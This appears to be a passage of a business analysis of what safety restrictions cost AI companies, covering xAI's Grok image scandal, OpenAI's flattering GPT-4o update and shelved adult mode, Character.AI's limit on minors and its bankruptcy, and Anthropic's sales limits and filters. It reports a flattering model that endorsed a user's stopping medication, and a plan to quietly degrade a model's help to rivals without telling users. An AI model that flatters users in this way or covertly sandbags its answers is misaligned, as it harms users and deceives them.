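xAI hasn't said how many people subscribed to make images, so the paywall's revenue is unknown. AI Forensics concluded that X "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability", and an audit of 43 incidents cited by Fontana and colleagues makes the same criticism. The incentive is still clear enough, because turning away free users costs xAI little and each one who subscribes brings in $8 a month. The ban of 14 January was a larger concession, because it took a feature away from people who were paying for it.

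The paywall did have one drawback for X, which was lost attention. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said on 6 January that engagement over four days that month had been the highest in the site's history. He didn't mention the images, but they were a large part of the activity on the site.

### Who pressed for each step

Governments were pressing xAI before it introduced the paywall. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. On 5 January the European Commission called the images unlawful, and Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, gave X until 9 January to explain itself, as RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns* reports. On 8 January the Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. xAI introduced the paywall on 9 January, the day of Ofcom's deadline. These governments wanted the images to stop, and nobody appears to have asked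 for a subscription requirement, so their pressure explains when xAI acted better than it explains what xAI chose to do.

Government pressure is a better explanation for the ban. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, so xAI was losing whole markets. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January, hours before X published the new rules. These rules came much closer to what critics had demanded and also applied to paying users.

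Three US senators also urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Nolan reported this on the day of the paywall, so their request may have come too late to influence the paywall, though it could have influenced the next step. Removal would have been a serious threat because it would have cut off both paying and free users.

No public evidence ties either step to advertisers or investors. The only investor complaint on record came months later, when SOC Investment Group objected to what SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and by then xAI's parent, had told prospective shareholders. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that the group's letter concerned staff departures at xAI and whether SpaceX should write down the value of xAI's assets.

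Evidence about employees is thin and mostly second-hand. heise online's *Scandal over sexualized deepfakes* relays a CNN report that Musk had long complained internally about "excessive censorship" of Grok, and that three senior employees resigned around the time of a meeting where he criticised the limits. It doesn't say that they left because of the limits. A lawsuit by the state of New Mexico alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the company about such images, but Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's announcement doesn't date the warnings. Few people were in a position to object, since Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited in Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). If staff did press for restrictions, Musk seems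 to have resisted them until governments stepped in.

### Regulators, courts and SpaceX's investors

By early December 2026, neither of the main European investigations had produced a decision. The Commission's case was still open in the week that an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that in October it narrowed its case to illegal content, after X fixed a fault that had let some users reach pornography without an age check. Ofcom has made no finding on the images. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom has also said that current British law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots, which helps explain why xAI could restrict Grok on X but not in the app.

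Thirty-five US state attorneys general asked xAI how it would prevent such images and "not just put behind a paywall" the tools that make them, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. Virginia alleges in its complaint that the paywall didn't stop the images and "simply made that generation profitable", according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). The state seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation. New Mexico sued on 1 December, naming Musk personally, seeking $5,000 per violation and asking the court to make the defendants give up their profits. Those profits would presumably include subscription income, if the state can show how much of it came from the images.

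xAI, which has renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly to tighten its protections and adjusts them as abusers change tactics. Its stated position is now broader than the January rules. It says that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place "on X or in Grok", and that it reports offenders to the police. It has brought at least three federal lawsuits against users, including the one against Harwood, whose alleged use of false names illustrates the weakness Ajder saw in relying on payment details.

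SpaceX had to describe these risks when it filed to sell shares to the public. In the prospectus, it acknowledges allegations that people used its AI products to make non-consensual explicit images and sexualised images of children. It warns that inquiries could cause it to lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past" (quoted in *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*, The Star, 2026). It also lists Grok's "spicy" mode as a separate risk. Companies include such warnings to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so these warnings aren't evidence that any investor asked for a restriction.

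The prospectus gives a rough idea of the legal risk in dollars. As of December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images (Zeff and Dave, 2026, *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*). It isn't clear how much of that relates to the images. If only a tenth did, or $53 million, xAI would still need about 550,000 more people paying $8 a month for a year to bring in that much, before counting the cost of serving them.

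## Engagement and restrictions at ChatGPT and Character.AI

Flattery, companionship and sexual content can bring people back to a chatbot, so limiting them can cost a subscription business more than the blocked messages would have earned. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, three days after releasing it, and shelved a planned erotic mode in March 2026. Character.AI, a start-up whose users chat with invented or celebrity characters, ended open-ended chats for minors in November 2025. It filed for bankruptcy eleven months later, but it had been spending far more than it earned since well before it restricted minors' chats.

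### What daily use is worth

A subscriber's value depends on how long they stay. Suppose each subscriber earns the provider $10 a month after costs and 10% of subscribers cancel every month. The average subscriber then stays ten months (1 divided by 0.10) and is worth $100. If a friendlier model cuts monthly cancellations to 8%, the average stay rises to twelve and a half months. Even if the extra conversation adds $1 a month in computing costs, the average subscriber is worth $112.50, a gain of $12.5 million across a million subscribers.

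A provider has to wait months to see which users renew their subscriptions, so it watches earlier signs, such as how many people return each day. This number is a reasonable measure of whether a product is useful, but it doesn't distinguish people who return because the advice was good from people who return because the chatbot agreed with everything. People who depend on a chatbot emotionally are likely to return often, which makes any limit on dependence look like a loss.

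### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it praise users excessively and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. People posted examples online, including one in which ChatGPT congratulated a user for stopping their medication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the new personality "annoying", and on 28 April the company began restoring the previous version.

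On 2 May, OpenAI published a review of what had gone wrong. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to produce higher-scoring ones. The score combines several signals, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes in the update had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

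Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and so did an A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that measured flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable test results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

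The New York Times reported in November 2025 that, according to employees, people who tried the new version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for the model's tone had noticed the flattery and discussed it before the launch. OpenAI's staff therefore raised the right objection in time, but the company launched the version anyway and withdrew it only after users complained in public. The withdrawal was still a real concession, since the version had done well on a measure OpenAI cared about.

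OpenAI faced a similar choice in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with a new model, GPT-5. Many users protested at losing a chatbot they had grown attached to, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. The restored version did not include the April update, so the episode shows how much some customers valued the model's ordinary warmth, not its worst flattery. It also shows that some people will pay to keep a chatbot they are attached to.

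The Times also reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The goal shows that OpenAI was still managing ChatGPT by daily use after it had learned that a flattering model can raise that number. It can't explain the launch of the flattering update, which came six months earlier.

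The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, are among the families suing OpenAI. They allege in an amended complaint that the company loosened its rules for conversations about self-harm to keep people engaged. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. The complaint is one side's account, and a target for daily users doesn't by itself show that anyone weakened a safeguard to meet it.

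### OpenAI's plan for an adult mode

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults from December. He argued that the company should "treat adult users like adults" and that it could now safely relax most of the restrictions it had imposed out of concern for users' mental health. OpenAI postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026, then shelved the feature without setting a new date. The Financial Times first reported the decision to shelve it on 25 March 2026, and most public information about the decision comes from the newspaper's anonymous sources.

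Part of the trouble was that relaxing the restriction took more technical work than keeping it. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) relays that engineers struggled to get explicit text reliably out of models that OpenAI had trained to avoid it. When they trained the models on data with sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out.

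OpenAI also had to keep minors out of Adult Mode, and planned to do so with software that guesses a user's age. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the software took minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases, and that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week. At that rate, the software would treat about 12 million minors as adults, though fewer would have been exposed because many would never have tried the feature. OpenAI could have misclassified fewer minors by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but this would have locked out more adults, the intended customers. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that the company said its error rate was within the industry's normal range.

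Three groups objected:

- OpenAI's advisory board on well-being opposed the plan unanimously. Its members worried about unhealthy emotional attachment, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach".
- Some employees questioned whether erotica fitted the company's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. One senior employee left over the plan and told the Financial Times that AI "shouldn't replace your friends or your family".
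- Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* adds that the scandal over Grok's sexualised images had alarmed them.

All three groups wanted what OpenAI eventually did, whereas xAI's paywall was not what governments had wanted when they pressed the company. The advisers had objected before OpenAI's decision, and Engadget describes a debate inside the company, while the feature was being delayed, over whether to release it at all. The dates of the investors' objections aren't public, and no one has reported that an investor threatened to withhold money.

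### Objections or a cull of side projects?

OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, in the same week. Sora used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue, and closing it ended a deal for Disney to invest $1 billion. OpenAI said it wanted to focus on productivity tools such as coding assistants and drop "side quests" such as Sora and the erotic chatbot. By this account, the company needed its engineers elsewhere and might have shelved the erotic chatbot even if nobody had objected.

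This explains the timing well, but it explains the earlier delays less well, because Engadget reported that the company spent part of that time debating whether to launch. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. A company that was only short of engineers would not need to promise that research, though such a promise can also be a tactful way to drop a product.

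The investors' objection overlaps with the rival explanation, because the investors who warned about reputation also reportedly preferred that OpenAI shift its focus to combining ChatGPT and its coding tools in a "super app" for business. In terms of the profit rule set out earlier, they thought that keeping the ban would lose little revenue (L) and avoid a lot of legal and reputational harm (H). OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that same week it listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors.

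The evidence supports the conclusion that investors strengthened a case against the feature that already rested on objections from advisers and staff and on the failed age checks. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, which is plausible but goes further than the evidence. The employees' influence is the hardest to isolate, but one resignation probably didn't settle the matter, since the feature was also late, legally risky and hard to build.

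Giving up the planned feature also cost OpenAI less than withdrawing one that people were already paying for. The company lost possible subscriptions, and Axios describes demand for AI erotica as booming, but existing customers lost nothing. Smaller companies already sell such chatbots, so they have probably picked up some of the users OpenAI turned away. OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely but never ruled it out, and there is no clear evidence that it has revived the plan since.

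### Character.AI and its younger users

Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, launched Character.AI in 2021, and by 2023 investors valued it at $1 billion. Most people used it for free. Subscriptions started at about $8 a month, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. The company added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026.

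Character.AI's subscription revenue never exceeded $2.8 million a month, according to a court declaration by Colin Adams, its last chief executive before the sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the figure from the news site 404 Media. At $8 a month per subscriber, that amount implies about 350,000 subscribers, or less than 2% of the roughly 20 million people who used the service each month.

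In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, alleging it was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families then sued, accusing the company of showing their children sexual content or encouraging self-harm and violence. The company agreed to settle five of the cases, including Garcia's, in early 2026, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

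On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit, Fortune (2025) reported. It also introduced age checks. Minors would lose the app's main feature but could still use it to make stories and videos with the characters.

Character.AI said it set the limit because of recent news reports and questions from regulators, as quoted in SiliconANGLE (2025). Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, also cited research suggesting that long-term chatbot use could be unhealthy. He accepted that the company might lose customers, saying "if it means some users churn, then some users churn", according to Coinlive's *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures*. He did not rule out lifting the limit if the technology became safer.

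No public evidence shows employees or investors asking for the limit. The two groups were also less distinct than usual, because the founders had returned to Google and left the start-up owned by its employees. *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures* reports that, under Anand, the company explored selling itself or raising hundreds of millions of dollars. A buyer or new backer would presumably have wanted the legal risk reduced, but nobody has reported that one made the limit a condition. Lawsuits and regulators are better documented as causes of the limit.

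### What the limit cost

Under 10% of Character.AI's users had said they were minors. Court papers give a similar share for the United States, where the owners of 2.1 million accounts declared that they were under 18 (Rijo, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, 2026), out of more than 21.6 million accounts (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). These figures rely on children telling the truth about their age, so the real share was probably higher.

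By a rough estimate, Character.AI would have lost at most about $530,000 a month in revenue and saved up to $1 million a month in computing if all two million minors had left and they were average users. The company's monthly revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million, or about 27 cents per user. In 2025 it spent an average of $10 million a month on computing, or 50 cents per user.

That calculation somewhat understates what the limit cost the company. Part of the computing went on training models, which costs the same however many people chat. Minors may also have used the service more than adults, or seen more ads, and the company had to pay for age checks, which would wrongly block some adults. Still, the limit seems to have cost little in the short run, and it may even have reduced the company's losses. It did more harm to growth, which matters to a start-up looking for buyers because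 it wants to show them a rising number of users.

### What the bankruptcy filings blame

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court application the next day, it said that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its failure to generate enough cash. Adams wrote in his declaration that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times". *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's notice to users, refers more vaguely to legal, regulatory and operational difficulties.

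| Possible cause | What the company said | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | Blamed directly | Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024, before the limit |
| Litigation and regulators | Blamed as a contributing factor | The company's banker said they put off bidders |
| The limit on minors | Not blamed in the passages quoted publicly | About 10% of users affected |
| Competition | Not blamed in the passages quoted publicly | CNN's report mentions ChatGPT and Gemini as rivals |

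The numbers support the emphasis on costs. Character.AI's revenue in its best month would have covered only about half of its average monthly computing bill in 2025, and the limit took effect five weeks before that year ended. The company then cut its spending by using cheaper chips and adapting freely available models instead of building its own. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing, about $7 million a month, and $19.7 million on salaries and benefits. In August it was still losing $8–9 million a month, so it would have lost money even if its computing had been free.

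Restoring minors' access wouldn't have closed that gap. If minors had brought in a tenth of the company's peak revenue, that income would have covered about 6% of the monthly loss. Even if they had made up 30% of users and revenue, the lost income would have been about $1.6 million a month, less than a fifth of the loss, before subtracting the cost of serving them.

The published figures don't make clear how much the litigation cost. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, summarises the filings as saying that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The lawsuits may have done more damage by discouraging new funding. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, reports the banker's view that litigation and regulatory risk had deterred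 bidders. The banker has an interest in blaming the poor result on something other than the sale process, but the explanation is believable because a buyer could inherit years of disputes with state governments.

The limit couldn't remove that risk because it didn't address harm that had allegedly already happened. Kentucky sued in January 2026, six weeks after open-ended chat for minors ended. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first such case by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the characters were designed to entice children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". The same limit in 2023 might have prevented some of the claims that later put off buyers.

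Competition may have mattered more than the company's statements suggest. Companion apps took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). That averages $50 million a month, about ten times what Character.AI took in during its best month. Most of the money people spent on AI companions therefore went to its rivals. It is unknown whether they chose those rivals because of the limit, the ads or the quality of the characters.

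Employees left Character.AI, and the company said that many had begun to doubt its long-term viability. Their worry was about their jobs and has no recorded link to the restriction. Shortly before the filing, 66 of the 86 remaining staff moved to Disney (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*). The company still had $59.4 million in cash, enough for about seven months at its August rate of loss.

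### A sale without the minors' accounts

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy. They reserved the right to object but had not yet opposed a particular buyer. The auction ended on 2 December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names the winner as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which bid over $32 million for the platform. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of that was cash. Disney is to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims.

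The two bids total about 5% of the company's 2023 valuation. The court must approve both, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December. The buyer is a new company owned by a venture fund, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026).

The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This goes further than the 2025 limit, which let minors keep their accounts, and it meets part of what the attorneys general wanted. The buyer has promised to maintain the platform's safety standards, but the announcement doesn't say whether it will keep barring minors who join later from open-ended chat. The new owners will face the same financial trade-offs as the old ones, with fewer staff and a much smaller purchase price to recover.

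### What advertising adds

Character.AI's accounts give some idea of how much ads add to its incentive to keep people talking. Its monthly advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in thirteen months, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. The company launched in-app ads only in mid-2025, so that period must include when it ended open-ended chat for minors. Ad sales evidently grew fivefold despite this restriction, though they might have grown faster without it.

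Ads earned Character.AI $2.5 million a month in 2026, about 36% of what it spent on computing. On average, then, a longer conversation with a free user still lost money. The incentive to prolong conversations becomes much stronger once an extra message earns more than it costs to answer, which could happen if advertisers pay more or computing gets cheaper.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. In January, it had published principles promising that ads wouldn't influence answers and that it wouldn't optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend in it. It also said it wouldn't show ads to users it believes are under 18, or next to sensitive subjects such as mental health. If OpenAI keeps to these rules, it earns no advertising money from a distressed teenager's long conversation, so ads don't create the most harmful incentive to prolong use. But the age rule depends on software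 that estimates users' ages, and software of this kind has mistaken 12% of minors for adults.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the test began. She wrote in the New York Times that she expected the first ads to follow the principles, but feared that the revenue would give the company strong reasons to override them later. The test continued after she resigned. A promise about time spent also doesn't rule out a target like the one in the October 2025 memo, because someone who opens ChatGPT for one minute every day counts as a daily user and may see an ad each time.

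## What limits on who may buy Claude cost Anthropic

Anthropic earns about four-fifths of its revenue from business customers who pay by usage, so refusing a sale should quickly reduce its income. Between September 2025 and June 2026 it restricted access to its Claude models three times. It stopped serving companies controlled from China and other unsupported regions, offered a model called Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and released Claude Fable 5 with broad filters and a policy of storing customers' data. Anthropic gave a dollar estimate of the cost only for the first restriction, equal to a few per cent of its revenue at the time. Customers most resisted the restrictions on Fable 5, which Anthropic loosened within three months.

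### Revenue and the customers behind it

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, gave outsiders their first detailed look at its accounts in October 2026. The company added third-quarter results a week later. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), except the figure for the first quarter of 2026, which is the nine-month total ($33.2 billion) minus the second and third quarters.

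| Quarter | Revenue | Rise on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion (144%) |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion (47%) |

Businesses that pay by usage supplied about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of their contracts let them cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Computing for customers' requests cost $2.4 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Refusing a dollar of sales could therefore cost Anthropic as much as 85 cents of margin, but only if no other customer wants the computing.

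It is harder to tell how much of Anthropic's revenue depends on a few big accounts. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that over 1,000 customers were each spending more than $1 million a year in April 2026, but the ten largest could still supply a large share of the total.

### The ban on companies controlled from China

Anthropic's terms already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies kept buying through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, extended the ban to any organisation controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Beijing company would lose access. If the stake were 40%,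 the firm would lose access only if the Beijing company controlled it in some other way. The Decoder relays a Financial Times report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected.

An unnamed Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Based on its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic was then earning about $5.5 billion a year. If the executive meant $100–300 million a year, the ban cost 2–5% of revenue. If the excluded companies' spending had then grown as fast as everyone else's, about twelvefold in a year, they would have been paying $1.2–3.7 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. But nobody outside Anthropic could check the executive's forecast, and the company had a reason to overstate the loss if it wanted credit for the sacrifice.

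Nothing seems to have compelled Anthropic to ban sales to Chinese firms. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) notes that more than a year later Anthropic was still warning investors that the US government might one day forbid it to serve customers linked to China. The published accounts don't describe employees or investors asking for the ban either. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) attributes it to Anthropic's leadership, which wanted to curb Beijing's use of the technology for military and intelligence purposes.

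Anthropic also had an openly stated business motive. It wanted to prevent distillation, the bulk collection of a model's answers to train a competing model. A Chinese AI company that paid Anthropic $10 million for Claude's answers might use them to build a cheaper substitute and take away far more than $10 million in sales. The announcement also promoted export controls, and a company can more easily ask a government to stop others from selling to China after giving up its own sales there.

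Of the three cases, the ban is still the best evidence that Anthropic is willing to give up revenue, since it turned away existing customers without a law requiring it. But it did so for both national security and protection from rivals, and these are hard to separate when the excluded customers include the companies most likely to copy the product. The ban also hurt the excluded companies, including any subsidiaries that used Claude only for ordinary office work.

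### Holding back Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic feared what attackers would do with the model, which was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. General customers had to wait for a model of the same class until 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters.

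Anthropic has not said what the wait cost. Suppose a general release would have raised its sales by 10% for two of the three months in the second quarter. The forgone revenue would be about $770 million, or nearly 7% of that quarter's total. The 10% is only an assumption, and the company's growth doesn't help much to test it. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* shows Anthropic's stated run-rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rising from over $30 billion in April to $47 billion in May despite the restriction, but a wider release might have made it rise faster.

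A general release of Mythos Preview would also have needed computing capacity that Anthropic may not have had. When Fable 5 came out, customers who paid by usage got full access at once. Subscribers got it at no extra charge for two weeks, after which Anthropic planned to make them buy usage credits until it had more capacity. This limit is unsurprising, because heavy subscribers can be expensive to serve. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 Claude plan could buy $8,000 worth of tokens. If capacity was already short in April, a general release would have taken computing away from other paying customers, and holding the model back cost Anthropic well under $770 million.

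Another explanation, offered by cynics, is that calling a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, expressed some sympathy for this view but found Fable impressive enough to believe that the caution was justified. A model can be dangerous even if saying so is good publicity, and that publicity would have been worth more to a company that could soon sell a version of the model to everyone, as Anthropic did.

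The US government has since become involved in decisions about who can use the unfiltered models. In September 2026 Anthropic offered the successor, Mythos 5.1, only to vetted US organisations and said it was working with the government to give more organisations access, including foreign ones. The sales Anthropic forgoes here therefore aren't good evidence of what it would give up on its own.

### Fable 5's filters

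At launch, Fable 5's filters covered cybersecurity, suspected distillation and most of biology and chemistry. Anthropic reported that the filters switched users to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate work would go to Opus 4.8 (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

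The filters lost Anthropic some sales compared with selling the model unfiltered, but they opened up a very large market compared with April's policy of selling it to almost nobody. Anthropic said its priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". That choice doesn't show that Anthropic was willing to lose money for safety, because a company in a hurry to sell a dangerous product might have made it too.

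The 5% figure also can't be converted directly into lost revenue, because Anthropic still charged for the weaker model's answers. But 5% is an average, and the filters made Fable nearly useless for some customers. A drug company whose researchers ask about biology all day might have cancelled all its business with Anthropic, including work the filters would not have affected.

Anthropic also restricted the use of Fable to develop rival frontier models. It first planned to make the model less effective at such work without telling the user, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After objections, it switched to openly handing the work to Opus 4.8. The restriction is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would give up revenue to restrict risky uses, because the sales at stake were tiny and it would have slowed Anthropic's competitors. Stratechery thinks Anthropic sincerely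 believes its safety arguments, but calls their fit with its business "the most beautiful coincidence in the world".

Anthropic loosened the filters in September 2026, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the changes as a response to customer feedback. Users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filter, partly because a rule change let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. The biology filter fired 85% less often on harmless elementary and medical questions, but professional biology research still went to the weaker models. Anthropic kept the restriction where it saw the most danger and relaxed it where customers were complaining about harmless work being blocked, which is roughly what a provider should do to reduce false positives without giving up the safeguard.

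### Storing customers' data

Anthropic introduced its 30-day storage rule with Fable 5 because some attacks only become visible across many sessions and accounts. The rule applied even to customers who bought through other companies' clouds. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned buyers that it overrode earlier agreements to store nothing.

Some of Anthropic's most valuable customers were the least able to accept its data retention rule. Banks, hospitals and law firms operate under rules about who may see their data, and adding a company that stores it can require them to rewrite contracts and notify clients. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* calls the rule an unforced error because OpenAI and other rivals still offered to store nothing. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the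 software company Box, predicted on an earnings call that Anthropic would change course "because they'll see it in the revenue".

Anthropic changed course on 1 September. Its new system, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, monitors data in the customer's own cloud account and sends warnings to the customer's staff. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers and doesn't charge for it, though cloud companies bill customers for the storage. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack, so customers who wanted to avoid monitoring had fewer alternatives.

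The system wasn't ready when Anthropic announced it, so in the meantime eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no stored data. In the same announcement, Anthropic explained that scanning each conversation separately and then discarding it was not enough to catch sophisticated misuse. It therefore suspended a protection that it considered necessary for catching such misuse, for some of its biggest customers. Exempting banks carried some risk even though they are unlikely to launch cyberattacks themselves. Anthropic had given the theft of business customers' passwords as one reason for storing data.

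This is the clearest case of outside pressure in Anthropic's record on these three restrictions. Buyers objected to one rule and got most of what they wanted in under three months. Anthropic's offer to leave the stored data with the customer also counts against Stratechery's suspicion that it would eventually train its models on that data, because a company that mainly wanted to collect the data would be unlikely to offer this. However, storage by Anthropic for 30 days is still the standard policy for everyone else.

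### Did the restrictions slow Anthropic's growth?

Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, the first full quarter after Fable 5's launch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists the data-storage rule among the possible causes and notes that Anthropic discusses it in the prospectus. Other possible causes he lists include customers' dislike of several Opus models, a strong new OpenAI model called Astra, and a seasonal dip.

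Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back would raise growth only from 47% to 52%, so it explains little of the slowdown. Businesses may also have been limiting their AI budgets. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) cites transaction data that the payments company Ramp collected from more than 85,000 US businesses, in which spending by the heaviest AI spenders peaked in July. But a general slowdown doesn't explain why Anthropic did worse than OpenAI, as Mowshowitz believes it did. Anthropic's growth was also going to slow at some point after its quarterly revenue nearly quadrupled in six months. Anthropic probably lost some business because of the storage rule, but with this many things changing at once, any estimate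 of how much would be guesswork.

A government order also interrupted sales. Within a week of Fable 5's launch, US officials used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to comply, and restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. The officials had apparently learned of a way around the filters. Stratechery reports that the discovery seems to have come from Amazon, an Anthropic investor, though nothing suggests that Amazon asked for a shutdown. This episode shows why strict filters might pay for themselves, since a government that distrusts a model's filters can stop all sales of it, not just the risky ones.

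### What Anthropic told investors about enforcement

Anthropic estimated in its prospectus that customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7–2.3 billion. It warned that stricter enforcement might reduce revenue and growth, but said it couldn't predict when or by how much. The estimate was already in the original October filing, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reported at the time.

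At the third quarter's level of sales, losing all those customers would cost $0.8–1.2 billion a quarter, proportionally more than the executive's estimate for the China ban. Anthropic wouldn't necessarily lose all of it, since a customer who broke one rule may also do plenty of permitted work. Commercial terms also forbid things other than dangerous uses, such as building competing models with Claude, so some of this enforcement would protect Anthropic's business more than the public.

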